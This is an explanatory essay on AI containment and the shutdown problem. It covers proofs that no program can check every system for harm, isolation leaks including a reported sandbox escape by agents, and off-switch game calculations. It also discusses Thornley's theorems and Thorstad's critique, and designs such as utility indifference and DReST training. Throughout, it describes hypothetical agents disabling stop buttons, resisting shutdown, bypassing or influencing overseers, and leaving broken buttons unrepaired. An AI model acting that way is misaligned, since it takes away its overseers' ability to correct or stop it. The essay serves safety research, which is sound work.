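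### Can a program check that the system is safe?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program could determine, for every AI system, whether releasing it would cause harm. Such a program would save keepers from having to rely on their own judgement, but they reason that it would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had written a checker, Halts, that always got this right, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the result is yes, Contrary runs forever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts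 predicts. Halts is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

The argument about harm builds on this result:

1. Suppose there is a checker, Harm(R, D), that always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the world so that this part can hurt nobody. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
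3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops on input I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply the checker to HaltHarm. Its answer reveals whether T stops.
5. Because T and I could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in effect, that there is no such number. If HaltHarm drops a crate on someone once the search succeeds, then nobody can know whether HaltHarm is dangerous without knowing whether Goldbach was right.

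The proof is sound, but it shows only that no single procedure works for every possible program, and a keeper has just one particular system to deal with. A reader of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, might wrongly conclude that mathematics rules out control altogether. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares the result with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to verify.

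Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection. They assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, so predicting its behaviour would mean predicting that of every program. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This seems right for an oracle that only returns text, but is less convincing for an agent whose harness runs whatever code the model writes.

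Unlike Turing's machines, real computers have limited memory. A sealed computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will run forever. The halting problem is therefore solvable in principle for any real computer, but this doesn't help in practice, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

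A checker could also approve only the programs it can prove safe and block all others. The theorem implies that such a checker would block some harmless programs, but not that it would ever approve a harmful one. The harder problem is describing "harm" and the outside world precisely enough for such a proof to be meaningful. CSER accepts that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody can predict in practice.

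The theorem does not rule out a timer or a power cut either. Alfonseca and colleagues count a system as containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Cutting the power every evening, whatever the system is doing, requires no prediction. It fails their definition because it also stops harmless activity. It still ends the run, but it does not make the hours before the power cut safe.

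### When isolation leaks

Isolation can fail without anyone being persuaded, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant, although the plant's control computers had no internet connection. In laboratory demonstrations, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have repeatedly extracted data from computers with no network connection.

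People wrote Stuxnet to attack a particular target, and the laboratory demonstrations provide little evidence of what an AI system could do unaided. But together these cases show that a disconnected computer may still be reachable. Operators who rely on isolation have to find every route in or out, including those that nobody designed as a connection.

### Isolation or power off?

Every restriction on an isolated system reduces its danger and its usefulness, and switching it off reduces both the most.

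| State of the system | What people can still get from it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated, free conversation | Explanations, designs, plans, code | Persuasion, harmful advice, leaks |
| Isolated, short and slow replies | Brief explanations | The same, with fewer arguments per hour |
| Isolated, yes or no only | Single answers without reasons | Wrong answers, leaks |
| Running with no output | Nothing | Leaks |
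| Power off | Nothing until someone restarts it | People acting on earlier answers; a restart |

Running a system with no output at all makes little sense, because nobody gets an answer and the risk of leaks remains. Alfonseca and colleagues note that completely isolating an AI, for instance in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, would forgo its benefits. Switching it off is safer and no less useful.

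With the other forms of isolation, the choice depends on what the answers are worth. Running the system is worthwhile on average only if b > p × L, where b is the value of a day's answers, p is the chance of a harmful failure that day, and L is the cost of the failure. If the answers are worth £10,000 a day and a failure would cost £100 million, the daily chance of failure has to be below 1 in 10,000. Even at exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%. The operators would also need a way to know that p is this small, and neither the role-plays nor the persuasion experiments provide one. If they isolated the system because it misbehaved, they have less reason to assume that p is low.

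Isolation may be worth some risk because investigators can still question the system and watch how it responds. With the power off, they can examine the stored weights and logs, but they have to run the model again to see how it responds to a new question.

Operators could combine isolation with shutdown by running an isolated copy for ten minutes at a time, always from the same stored files, and cutting the power in between. This limits the time the system has to persuade anyone and prevents it from building on earlier conversations, provided nobody saves its notes. The method works less well if the same person asks the questions every day, because that person will remember the earlier answers.

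## Why an agent might prevent its own shutdown

Running a system for ten minutes at a time is safe only if the system doesn't tamper with the timer. Several researchers argue that a system could have a reason to do so without fearing death, because almost any task gives it a reason to stay on. In their arguments, an agent is anything that chooses its actions according to preferences. "Preferences" here describes how the agent behaves and does not imply that it feels anything.

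### The instrumental argument

Stephen Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so staying on helps it reach its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this reasoning, while some people at his lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

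The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 10 points to the robot, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected utility is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Disabling the switch raises this to 10, so the robot gains overall if it gives up less than half a point to do so. The calculation is the same for a robot that posts letters or looks for prime numbers. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including staying in existence.

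An agent with a reason to resist shutdown must also know that people can switch it off and be able to interfere. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) mentions MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which almost certainly lacks both. Other considerations may also outweigh the agent's reason to resist. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes self-protection as a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. For example, a coffee robot that loses two points whenever it disobeys a person would not disobey by disabling its off switch to gain half a point.

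### The off-switch game

The coffee robot treats the person at the switch as an obstacle. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what the person wants but is unsure what that is.

Suppose a warehouse robot is considering moving some crates into a side aisle. There is a 60% chance that this would help the manager, which is worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that it would block a route she needs, which is worth −10. She knows which is the case and the robot does not. Because the robot's aim is to serve her, it values the outcomes as she does. It has three options:

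- It can act without giving her a chance to intervene, for instance by disabling its off switch. On average this yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. If she never makes a mistake, she allows the move when it is good and stops it when it is bad, which yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting beats acting by 4 points, which is the average loss the human prevents by switching the robot off (0.4 × 10). Waiting is still better if the robot is 99% sure the action is good, though only by 9.9 points to 9.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could do either good or harm. Being switched off by such a human is, in a sense, good for the robot,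 because it happens only when the action would have done harm.

Real managers make mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the right answer is. The robot then gets the benefit of a good move with probability 0.6 × (1 − e) and the harm of a bad one with probability 0.4 × e, so waiting yields:

10 × 0.6 × (1 − e) − 10 × 0.4 × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than the 2 points from acting only while e is below 0.4. At e = 0.5 her answer is no better than a coin toss, and waiting yields 1 point. Hadfield-Menell's group compares such a press to lightning, which can also switch a robot off but gives it no information about what it should have done.

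With equal gains and losses, a robot that leans towards acting should wait only if the manager is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 60% sure can tolerate an error rate of up to 40%, and one that is 99% sure can tolerate only 1%. If the robot is certain that the move is good, waiting yields 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. A robot that is certain but mistaken has the same incentive to bypass the manager as one that is certain and right, so she can't correct it when correction is most needed.

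Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler does not, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine may treat a competent adult like the toddler.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In the original game, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 5, she wrongly stops an action worth 10 points about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 point about 45% of the time. This gives the robot more reason to wait on important decisions, provided she recognises that they are important.

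The result also depends on the robot losing nothing by asking. If it loses 4 points or more while it waits for a reply, it does at least as well by acting without asking. The result depends, too, on the manager being the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide. If it could learn the answer for certain from a floor plan, it would earn the full 6 points without her, and because she sometimes makes mistakes, it would have a reason to keep her away from the switch while it checked the plan.

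### When each side knows something the other does not

The warehouse manager knows everything relevant about the crates, but the people in charge of a fast and complicated system usually don't know everything relevant about it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies what happens when the human and the machine each have only part of the information. It still assumes that both want the same outcome and that the human reasons perfectly.

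In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to suit either version, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows the value of running the code, and not running it has a value of 0.

| Her computer | Old code | New code |
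|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses and they get 0. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

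They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then infers from the question that the code is new, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 1.75, which is the highest they can achieve. To achieve it, the assistant must act without asking her in half the cases, for her benefit, even though she never makes a mistake with the information she has.

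If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could decide correctly every time, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the machine can communicate everything it has observed. But they also prove that a channel too limited to carry all its observations can make the machine wait less often than it would with no channel. An operator who reads a two-line summary of a long plan is relying on such a limited channel.

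Giving the human more information of her own can also make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the assistant's best policy is to ask every time if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking, which yields 1.33 on average, compared with about 1.17 for asking every time. Her extra information makes a better division of labour possible, but that division leaves fewer decisions to her. The intuition that a machine should defer more to a better-informed person does hold at the extremes. A machine can always defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows.

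Garber's group leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. The game has only one round, and the machine shares the human's payoffs, but it can still matter that the machine bypasses her. The payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, which could include having the final say. Observers would also struggle to tell whether an assistant that runs code without permission does so because this is best for her or for some other purpose.

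### Agents with other goals

Thornley argues that developers don't yet know how to build agents that always do what people want, so they should look for another way to make sure people can turn agents off. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. As a made-up example, suppose continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and stopping is worth 4.

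| Action | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |

Preventing the press gains the agent 2.4 points over leaving the button alone. This is the reduction in the chance of a press (0.4) multiplied by the difference in points between running and stopping (6). If tampering loses the agent no points, the gain is positive however small that difference is. If stopping were worth more than running, the agent would instead try to get someone to press the button, and it would be hard to get any work out of it.

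Thornley's first theorem reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the agent assigns numbers to outcomes. It applies to agents that meet six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** Which of two prospects the agent prefers does not depend on what else is available.
- **Backward Induction.** The agent thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it will do, or what will happen to it, after each action.
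- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** The agent does not mind tampering with the button as such and cares only about the rest of what happens.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** Shifting probability between outcomes that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
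- **Better Chances.** If the agent prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B, and the reverse also holds.

According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the other outcome. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Because the agent thinks ahead, it treats each of its three actions as a gamble between running on and shutting down.
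2. Because it does not mind tampering as such, the prizes in the three gambles are equally good and only the odds differ.
3. Because it prefers better chances of a better outcome, it chooses the action with the best odds of the outcome it prefers.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference between running and stopping, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such an agent would be hard to make useful. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long one and find between zero and five facts in either. For runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between finding three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short run, because it prefers three facts in a long run to two. It therefore cares how long it runs. The agent can be indifferent between any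 given short run and at most one long run, so it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long run.

This theorem also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or finds them equally good. A forum post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, explains the conflict. People want an agent to use resources to get better results, but never to use them to change whether anyone presses the button. An agent with complete preferences generally cannot do both.

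Tampering usually takes time and energy. The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to avoid shutdown. A useful fact-finding agent should be willing to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. If it is, and if it places no value on an extra day in which it finds nothing, it will also give up 50 facts today to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from finding 101 tomorrow. It could protect itself from the button with all the resources it would have used to find those 50 facts. Patience is also part of what makes an agent good at long tasks.

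The proofs are in little doubt, but people disagree about how likely real AI systems are to meet the conditions, and about how much follows if they do. Thornley intends the proofs partly as a guide for designers, who must make an agent break at least one of the conditions.

### What goals would the agent have?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines whether these arguments support the claim that it would be hard to design a competent agent that people could shut down before it caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). He concludes that each argument needs substantial extra assumptions.

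He objects that the instrumental argument covers only one goal at a time. A robot has a reason to stay on if its goal is to fetch coffee, but it may also care about people's wishes, which would give it a reason to let them switch it off. Predicting what the robot will do requires knowing all its goals and how much each matters to it. The argument is weaker still when the predicted result is a catastrophe that leaves no people, because the robot could then no longer do most of the things it might want to do for them. An advocate of the argument would have to show that agents are likely to place little or no weight on human welfare, or that something else would outweigh it.

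Thorstad cites J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2025) among the works that question instrumental convergence itself. Gallow accepts that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would lean towards certain choices, such as ones that leave it more options later. But he thinks this is at best weak support for the prediction that advanced AI will lead to catastrophe.

One reply is that an agent must care about people's wishes enough to outweigh what it gains by resisting shutdown. Take the agent that gains 2.4 points by hindering the button, and suppose developers have trained it to treat tampering as a loss of 3 points. It will leave the button alone. But if it then finds an opportunity that makes running on worth 100 points instead of 10, hindering the button gains 0.4 × 96 = 38.4 points, which outweighs the 3-point loss. Thornley warns that an aversion strong enough in training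 may be too weak later. The example assumes that the aversion has a fixed size, though. A person who refuses to steal £10 may well refuse to steal £1,000 too, and an agent's respect for instructions might work the same way.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

Nobody can determine an agent's goals in advance, so some researchers have tried to show that most possible goals would give an agent a reason to stay on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took this approach in 2023, building on work by Alexander Turner and others on why agents might seek power. Thorstad describes their argument and then criticises it.

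Training rewards an agent in some situations but never exposes it to others. Many different reward functions (rules that assign a value to each situation) would have produced the right behaviour in training but assign different values to the situations the agent never met. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these functions. They then place it in a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to other situations, including some it can return to repeatedly.

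Suppose one of these reward functions gives 3 points per step for being off and 1 point per step for stacking crates, which the agent could do indefinitely. An agent that learned this function would shut down. Swapping the two values gives a function that fits the training equally well, because neither state occurred in training, but an agent that learned it would stack crates instead, provided it gave enough weight to the distant future. Every function that favours shutdown can be paired in this way with one that favours stacking crates, so the chance of a shutdown is at most about one half. With nine such activities, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that favour an activity instead, and the limit falls to about one in ten.

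Thorstad disputes the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but having all these options does not make them less likely to walk away, because they have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. He argues that current AI systems also learn general concepts, so a model that would not steal a garden snake probably would not steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent might learn from other instructions that it should honour a request to shut down.

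This seems a serious problem for the theorem as a prediction about current systems. A weaker worry remains, which is that developers may give agents little practice with shutdown requests or severe risks, so the agents may have few similar examples to generalise from. Thorstad agrees that more such practice might make agents safer, but points out that this is a separate argument, which the theorem does not establish. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not claim that their shutdown situations are common or would involve a catastrophe.

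### What a request changes

Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, whereas safety depends on what it prefers afterwards. He gives the example of his dog, which generally prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks. Once he tells it to drop something, it prefers to drop it, and does.

A request could change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. Suppose again that stopping is worth 4 and continuing is worth 10 if all goes well, but a disaster would be worth −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 9, and it prefers to continue. An urgent request to stop suggests that people have noticed something wrong. If the request leads the agent to raise its estimate to 2%, continuing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000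 = −10.2, and it prefers to stop. Such an agent could satisfy all six of Thornley's conditions and would now help people press the button. The robot in the off-switch game waits for the manager for the same reason.

An agent that cares about obeying people may dislike tampering with its shutdown button after they have told it to stop, even if the results are otherwise identical. The theorem assumes that an agent does not mind tampering in itself, so it would not apply to this agent.

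Both effects rely on assumptions. The agent changes its estimate only if it believes the person knows something it does not, and the off-switch game shows how a very confident agent can dismiss a person's judgement as an error. The agent must also count the disaster as a loss. A request can only influence what the agent does after receiving it, so an agent that expects a request might act earlier, perhaps by hiding whatever would have prompted it. Thorstad includes not preventing requests in his definition of the problem, but his example with the dog begins after the command has been given.

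Thornley had considered training an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button, but doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. If developers rewarded the agent for not blocking a person's way to the button, it might learn only not to block the way. It could still talk the person out of pressing the button, build a decoy, recruit another agent to block the way, or make a copy of itself that ignores the button. Developers could train against each of these methods, but they would not know whether the agent had learned a general rule or just a list of forbidden methods. Thorstad replies that such specific training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise inclined to resist requests and cause disasters, which is the point in dispute.

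### From some resistance to catastrophe

Thorstad expects general agreement that some AI systems will resist shutdown in some situations, but he questions whether it follows that an agent would continue towards a catastrophe after people had emphatically told it to stop. An agent can sometimes fail to do what people want and still care whether they survive, just as his dog often disobeys him but is not going to eat him. He considers the experimental evidence too limited to support the stronger claim, partly because the best-known test of resistance involved unfinished maths problems and no serious harm.

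Advocates of the shutdown arguments could reasonably reply that even a small probability of an extreme outcome justifies precautions. They would still need some grounds for estimating that probability, and the theorems do not provide a number. Precautions also have drawbacks. Thorstad argues, for example, that some proposed remedies make agents noticeably worse at their work.

Thornley and Thorstad are to some extent answering different questions. Thornley asks whether people can be sure that an agent will let them stop it, while Thorstad asks whether there is good reason to expect that it will resist. Both can be right, because the case for expecting catastrophic resistance may be weak even if nobody can rule it out. An operator who relies on an off switch needs to be sure that the agent will let it work. The operator also has reason to worry about resistance far short of a catastrophe,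 because a warehouse robot that disables its stop button to finish a delivery can crush someone.

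## Designing agents that accept shutdown

Designers who worry that an agent will tamper with its off switch can try to change what it gains by tampering. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong set out what a good design should achieve. Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist attempts to correct it or switch it off. As Thorstad lists their requirements, a corrigible agent should:

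- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes, for instance when it builds other agents.

Most proposed designs focus on getting an agent to let people turn it off, and do less to ensure that it keeps its off switch working or that any agents it creates can also be shut down. A warehouse robot that stops whenever the manager presses the button would still fall short if it ignored a loose cable behind the button, or if it wrote a program to run the night shift and gave that program no button.

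### Compensating the agent for being stopped

An agent that values running at 10 points and stopping at 4 has a reason to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues examined a way to remove that reason, called utility indifference, based on work by Armstrong. When someone stops the agent, this method adds the points it would have gained by continuing to run. Here that is 6 points, so stopping is worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as running. The agent then expects 10 points whether it leaves the button alone, prevents a press or causes one. If tampering takes any effort, the agent does best to leave the button alone.

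The credit adjusts to circumstances. If the agent finds an opportunity that makes running worth 100 points, the credit grows to 96, whereas a fixed penalty for tampering might now be too small. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) describes how such an agent comes to obey the button. The agent has one utility function for its normal work and another that values being off, and pressing the button replaces the first with the second. The credit is meant to make the agent indifferent, before the press, to whether this change happens.

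The credit has to be exactly right. If it is 5.9 points, the agent gains 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 points by reducing the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. If it is 6.1 points, the agent gains the same amount by raising the chance to 90%. Goldstein and Robinson think training an agent to hold such a precise balance would be considerably harder than training it to pursue one simple goal.

Indifference also leaves the agent with no reason to repair its shutdown button or to put one in the agents it builds, though people would want it to do both. Suppose the button breaks, and repairing it would take effort worth 1 point. The agent expects 9 points if it repairs the button and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button broken.

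Another problem is that an indifferent agent plans as if nobody will ever stop it. Suppose a robot can move a crate in two ways. The careful way is worth 10 if the robot finishes and 4 if someone stops it halfway. The fast way is worth 10.5 if the robot finishes but −50 if someone stops it halfway, because the crate falls. To make the robot indifferent to being stopped, its designers have to credit it with the value it would lose, which is 6 for the careful way and 60.5 for the fast way. The careful way then counts as 10 and the fast way as 10.5 whether or not someone stops the robot, so it chooses the fast way even when someone will almost certainly stop it.

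Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tries to fill one of these gaps with a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. He proves that the layer works for arbitrarily capable agents in a large set of "non-hostile universes" and illustrates the proofs with a simulator. A hostile universe may contain something strong enough to break the layer, such as a determined attacker, and Holtman leaves open how to make the agent fail gracefully in that case.

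### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Utility indifference requires designers to specify how the agent values outcomes, but many agents learn what to do from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent may learn to avoid places where people tend to stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong imagine a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off outdoors and carries it in, so the robot may learn to stay inside.

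Whether an agent learns to avoid human interruption depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose a robot earns 7 points for sorting boxes inside. If it goes outside, it can earn 10 points for fetching a box or 2 for returning without one, but half the time people make it return without one.

The Sarsa algorithm scores going outside by what the robot actually does there, including what people make it do. That gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points, less than the 7 for staying inside, so the robot learns to stay in. Another algorithm, Q-learning, scores going outside by the best action available there. That gives 10 points however often people interrupt the robot, so it keeps going out.

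Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. A small modification gives Sarsa the same property. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) counts this approach among only three proposals for shutdownable agents backed by experiments.

The proof covers interruptions that temporarily override the agent's actions before it resumes learning. It also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so people cannot interrupt it every time. It has little bearing on permanent shutdown. It also does not cover an agent that can reason about the future, which might read in an email that somebody intends to stop it, even if nobody has interrupted it before. Developers commonly train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions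 the model actually takes, so the result for Q-learning does not automatically apply to these models.

### Making the agent neutral about when it stops

Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume that an agent's preferences are complete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from its start until someone shuts it down. The agent may prefer one ten-hour life to another, but has no preference between any ten-hour life and any eleven-hour life.

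Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. He illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No scores for the three flavours could represent this, because pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint, while one mint scored higher than the other. A large enough change, such as adding raisins to the mint, would still give this person a preference between mint and pistachio. A POST-agent, however, has no preference between lives of different lengths, however much better or worse one of them becomes.

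Having no preference among lengths of life seems to imply that the agent will choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that outside simple test environments, agents never choose between definite lengths of life. A competent agent always thinks each length is possible whatever it does, so its actions only shift the probabilities. He argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probabilities between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Similarly, a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally will not bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin.

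In Thornley's main example, nobody has succeeded in giving the agent good goals, and it cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or resist it, and resisting uses up one paperclip.

| Action | Chance of the shorter life | Paperclips in the shorter life | Chance of the longer life | Paperclips in the longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |

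Suppose that resisting shutdown gives an agent a 10% chance of a shorter run with no paperclips and a 90% chance of a longer run with two, while allowing shutdown gives it a 90% chance of a shorter run with one paperclip and a 10% chance of a longer run with three. An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists, because resisting yields 1.8 on average and allowing yields 1.2. A POST-agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing yields one more paperclip at either length, so the POST-agent allows the shutdown. Thornley proves that a POST-agent that meets some further conditions, which he expects of any competent agent, never resists when resisting gives a worse result at every length.

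The proof does not cover resistance that the agent can carry out without giving anything up. For example, the shortest route for a robot's crates might run in front of the stop button, where the crates would pile up. Using that route gets more crates delivered however long the robot runs, so a neutral robot would choose it. The manager then could not reach the button, even though the robot was not trying to block it. A neutral agent also won't use resources to repair a broken button, because a working button changes the chances of an early stop.

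Some critics expect an agent with incomplete preferences to fill in the gaps to avoid losses. For example, an agent might prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint but have no preference between pistachio and either one. It might then swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and pistachio for plain mint, ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Philosophers dispute whether sticking to a plan is always rational, but for an engineer it is enough that an agent can do it.

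### Training for neutrality

To produce such agents, Thornley and his co-authors developed a reward function called DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In each round, collecting a coin worth c earns it:

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the round number, k is the number of lengths available, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the current length, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

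Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short run in both of the first two rounds. In the third round, another short run multiplies its reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a long run multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11, so the agent gets more reward by varying the length. It can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much as it can in the time. Dividing by m keeps the long run from giving a higher reward just because it offers bigger coins.

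Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested the method on simple agents that collected coins on a grid, where stepping on a certain square delayed shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs and still collected coins effectively. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for always choosing the same length, to 1, for an even split between two lengths. The ordinary agents scored 0 and the DReST agents about 0.75, slightly more even than an 80:20 split (0.72).

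Cullen's group also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the game. In 1,000 new cases, a model trained with ordinary rewards always delayed the shutdown and took the bigger coin. The DReST model delayed the shutdown in 436 cases and not in the other 564, and it always took the best coin available for the game length it had chosen.

Another test came closer to actual shutdown resistance. In 100 written scenarios, a model chose between influencing a human overseer, which earned more on average, and leaving the oversight intact, which earned more for any given length of run. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. The drop is large, but a model choosing at random would influence the overseer about 50% of the time. If Thornley's argument is right, a neutral agent would leave the overseer alone every time,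 so the result may show only that the model had learned to choose at random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports an experiment in which four language models could give something up to influence when a shutdown occurred. Compared with ordinary training, DReST training reduced the share of answers in which they did so by 5 to 20 percentage points, and by 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain. The effect appeared in all four models, but it fell far short of the complete absence of resistance that the theory predicts.

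### Ranking the stop command above everything else

An agent with a fixed aversion to tampering will still tamper if it stands to gain enough. Designers could prevent this by giving the stop command absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying it. The agent would then rank its options lexicographically, meaning that it would consider task success only when choosing between options that are equally obedient, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first.

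Benavoli and colleagues argue for non-Archimedean utilities in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). Ordinary numbers are Archimedean, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any large one. With non-Archimedean utilities, obeying one command can be worth more than any number of deliveries.

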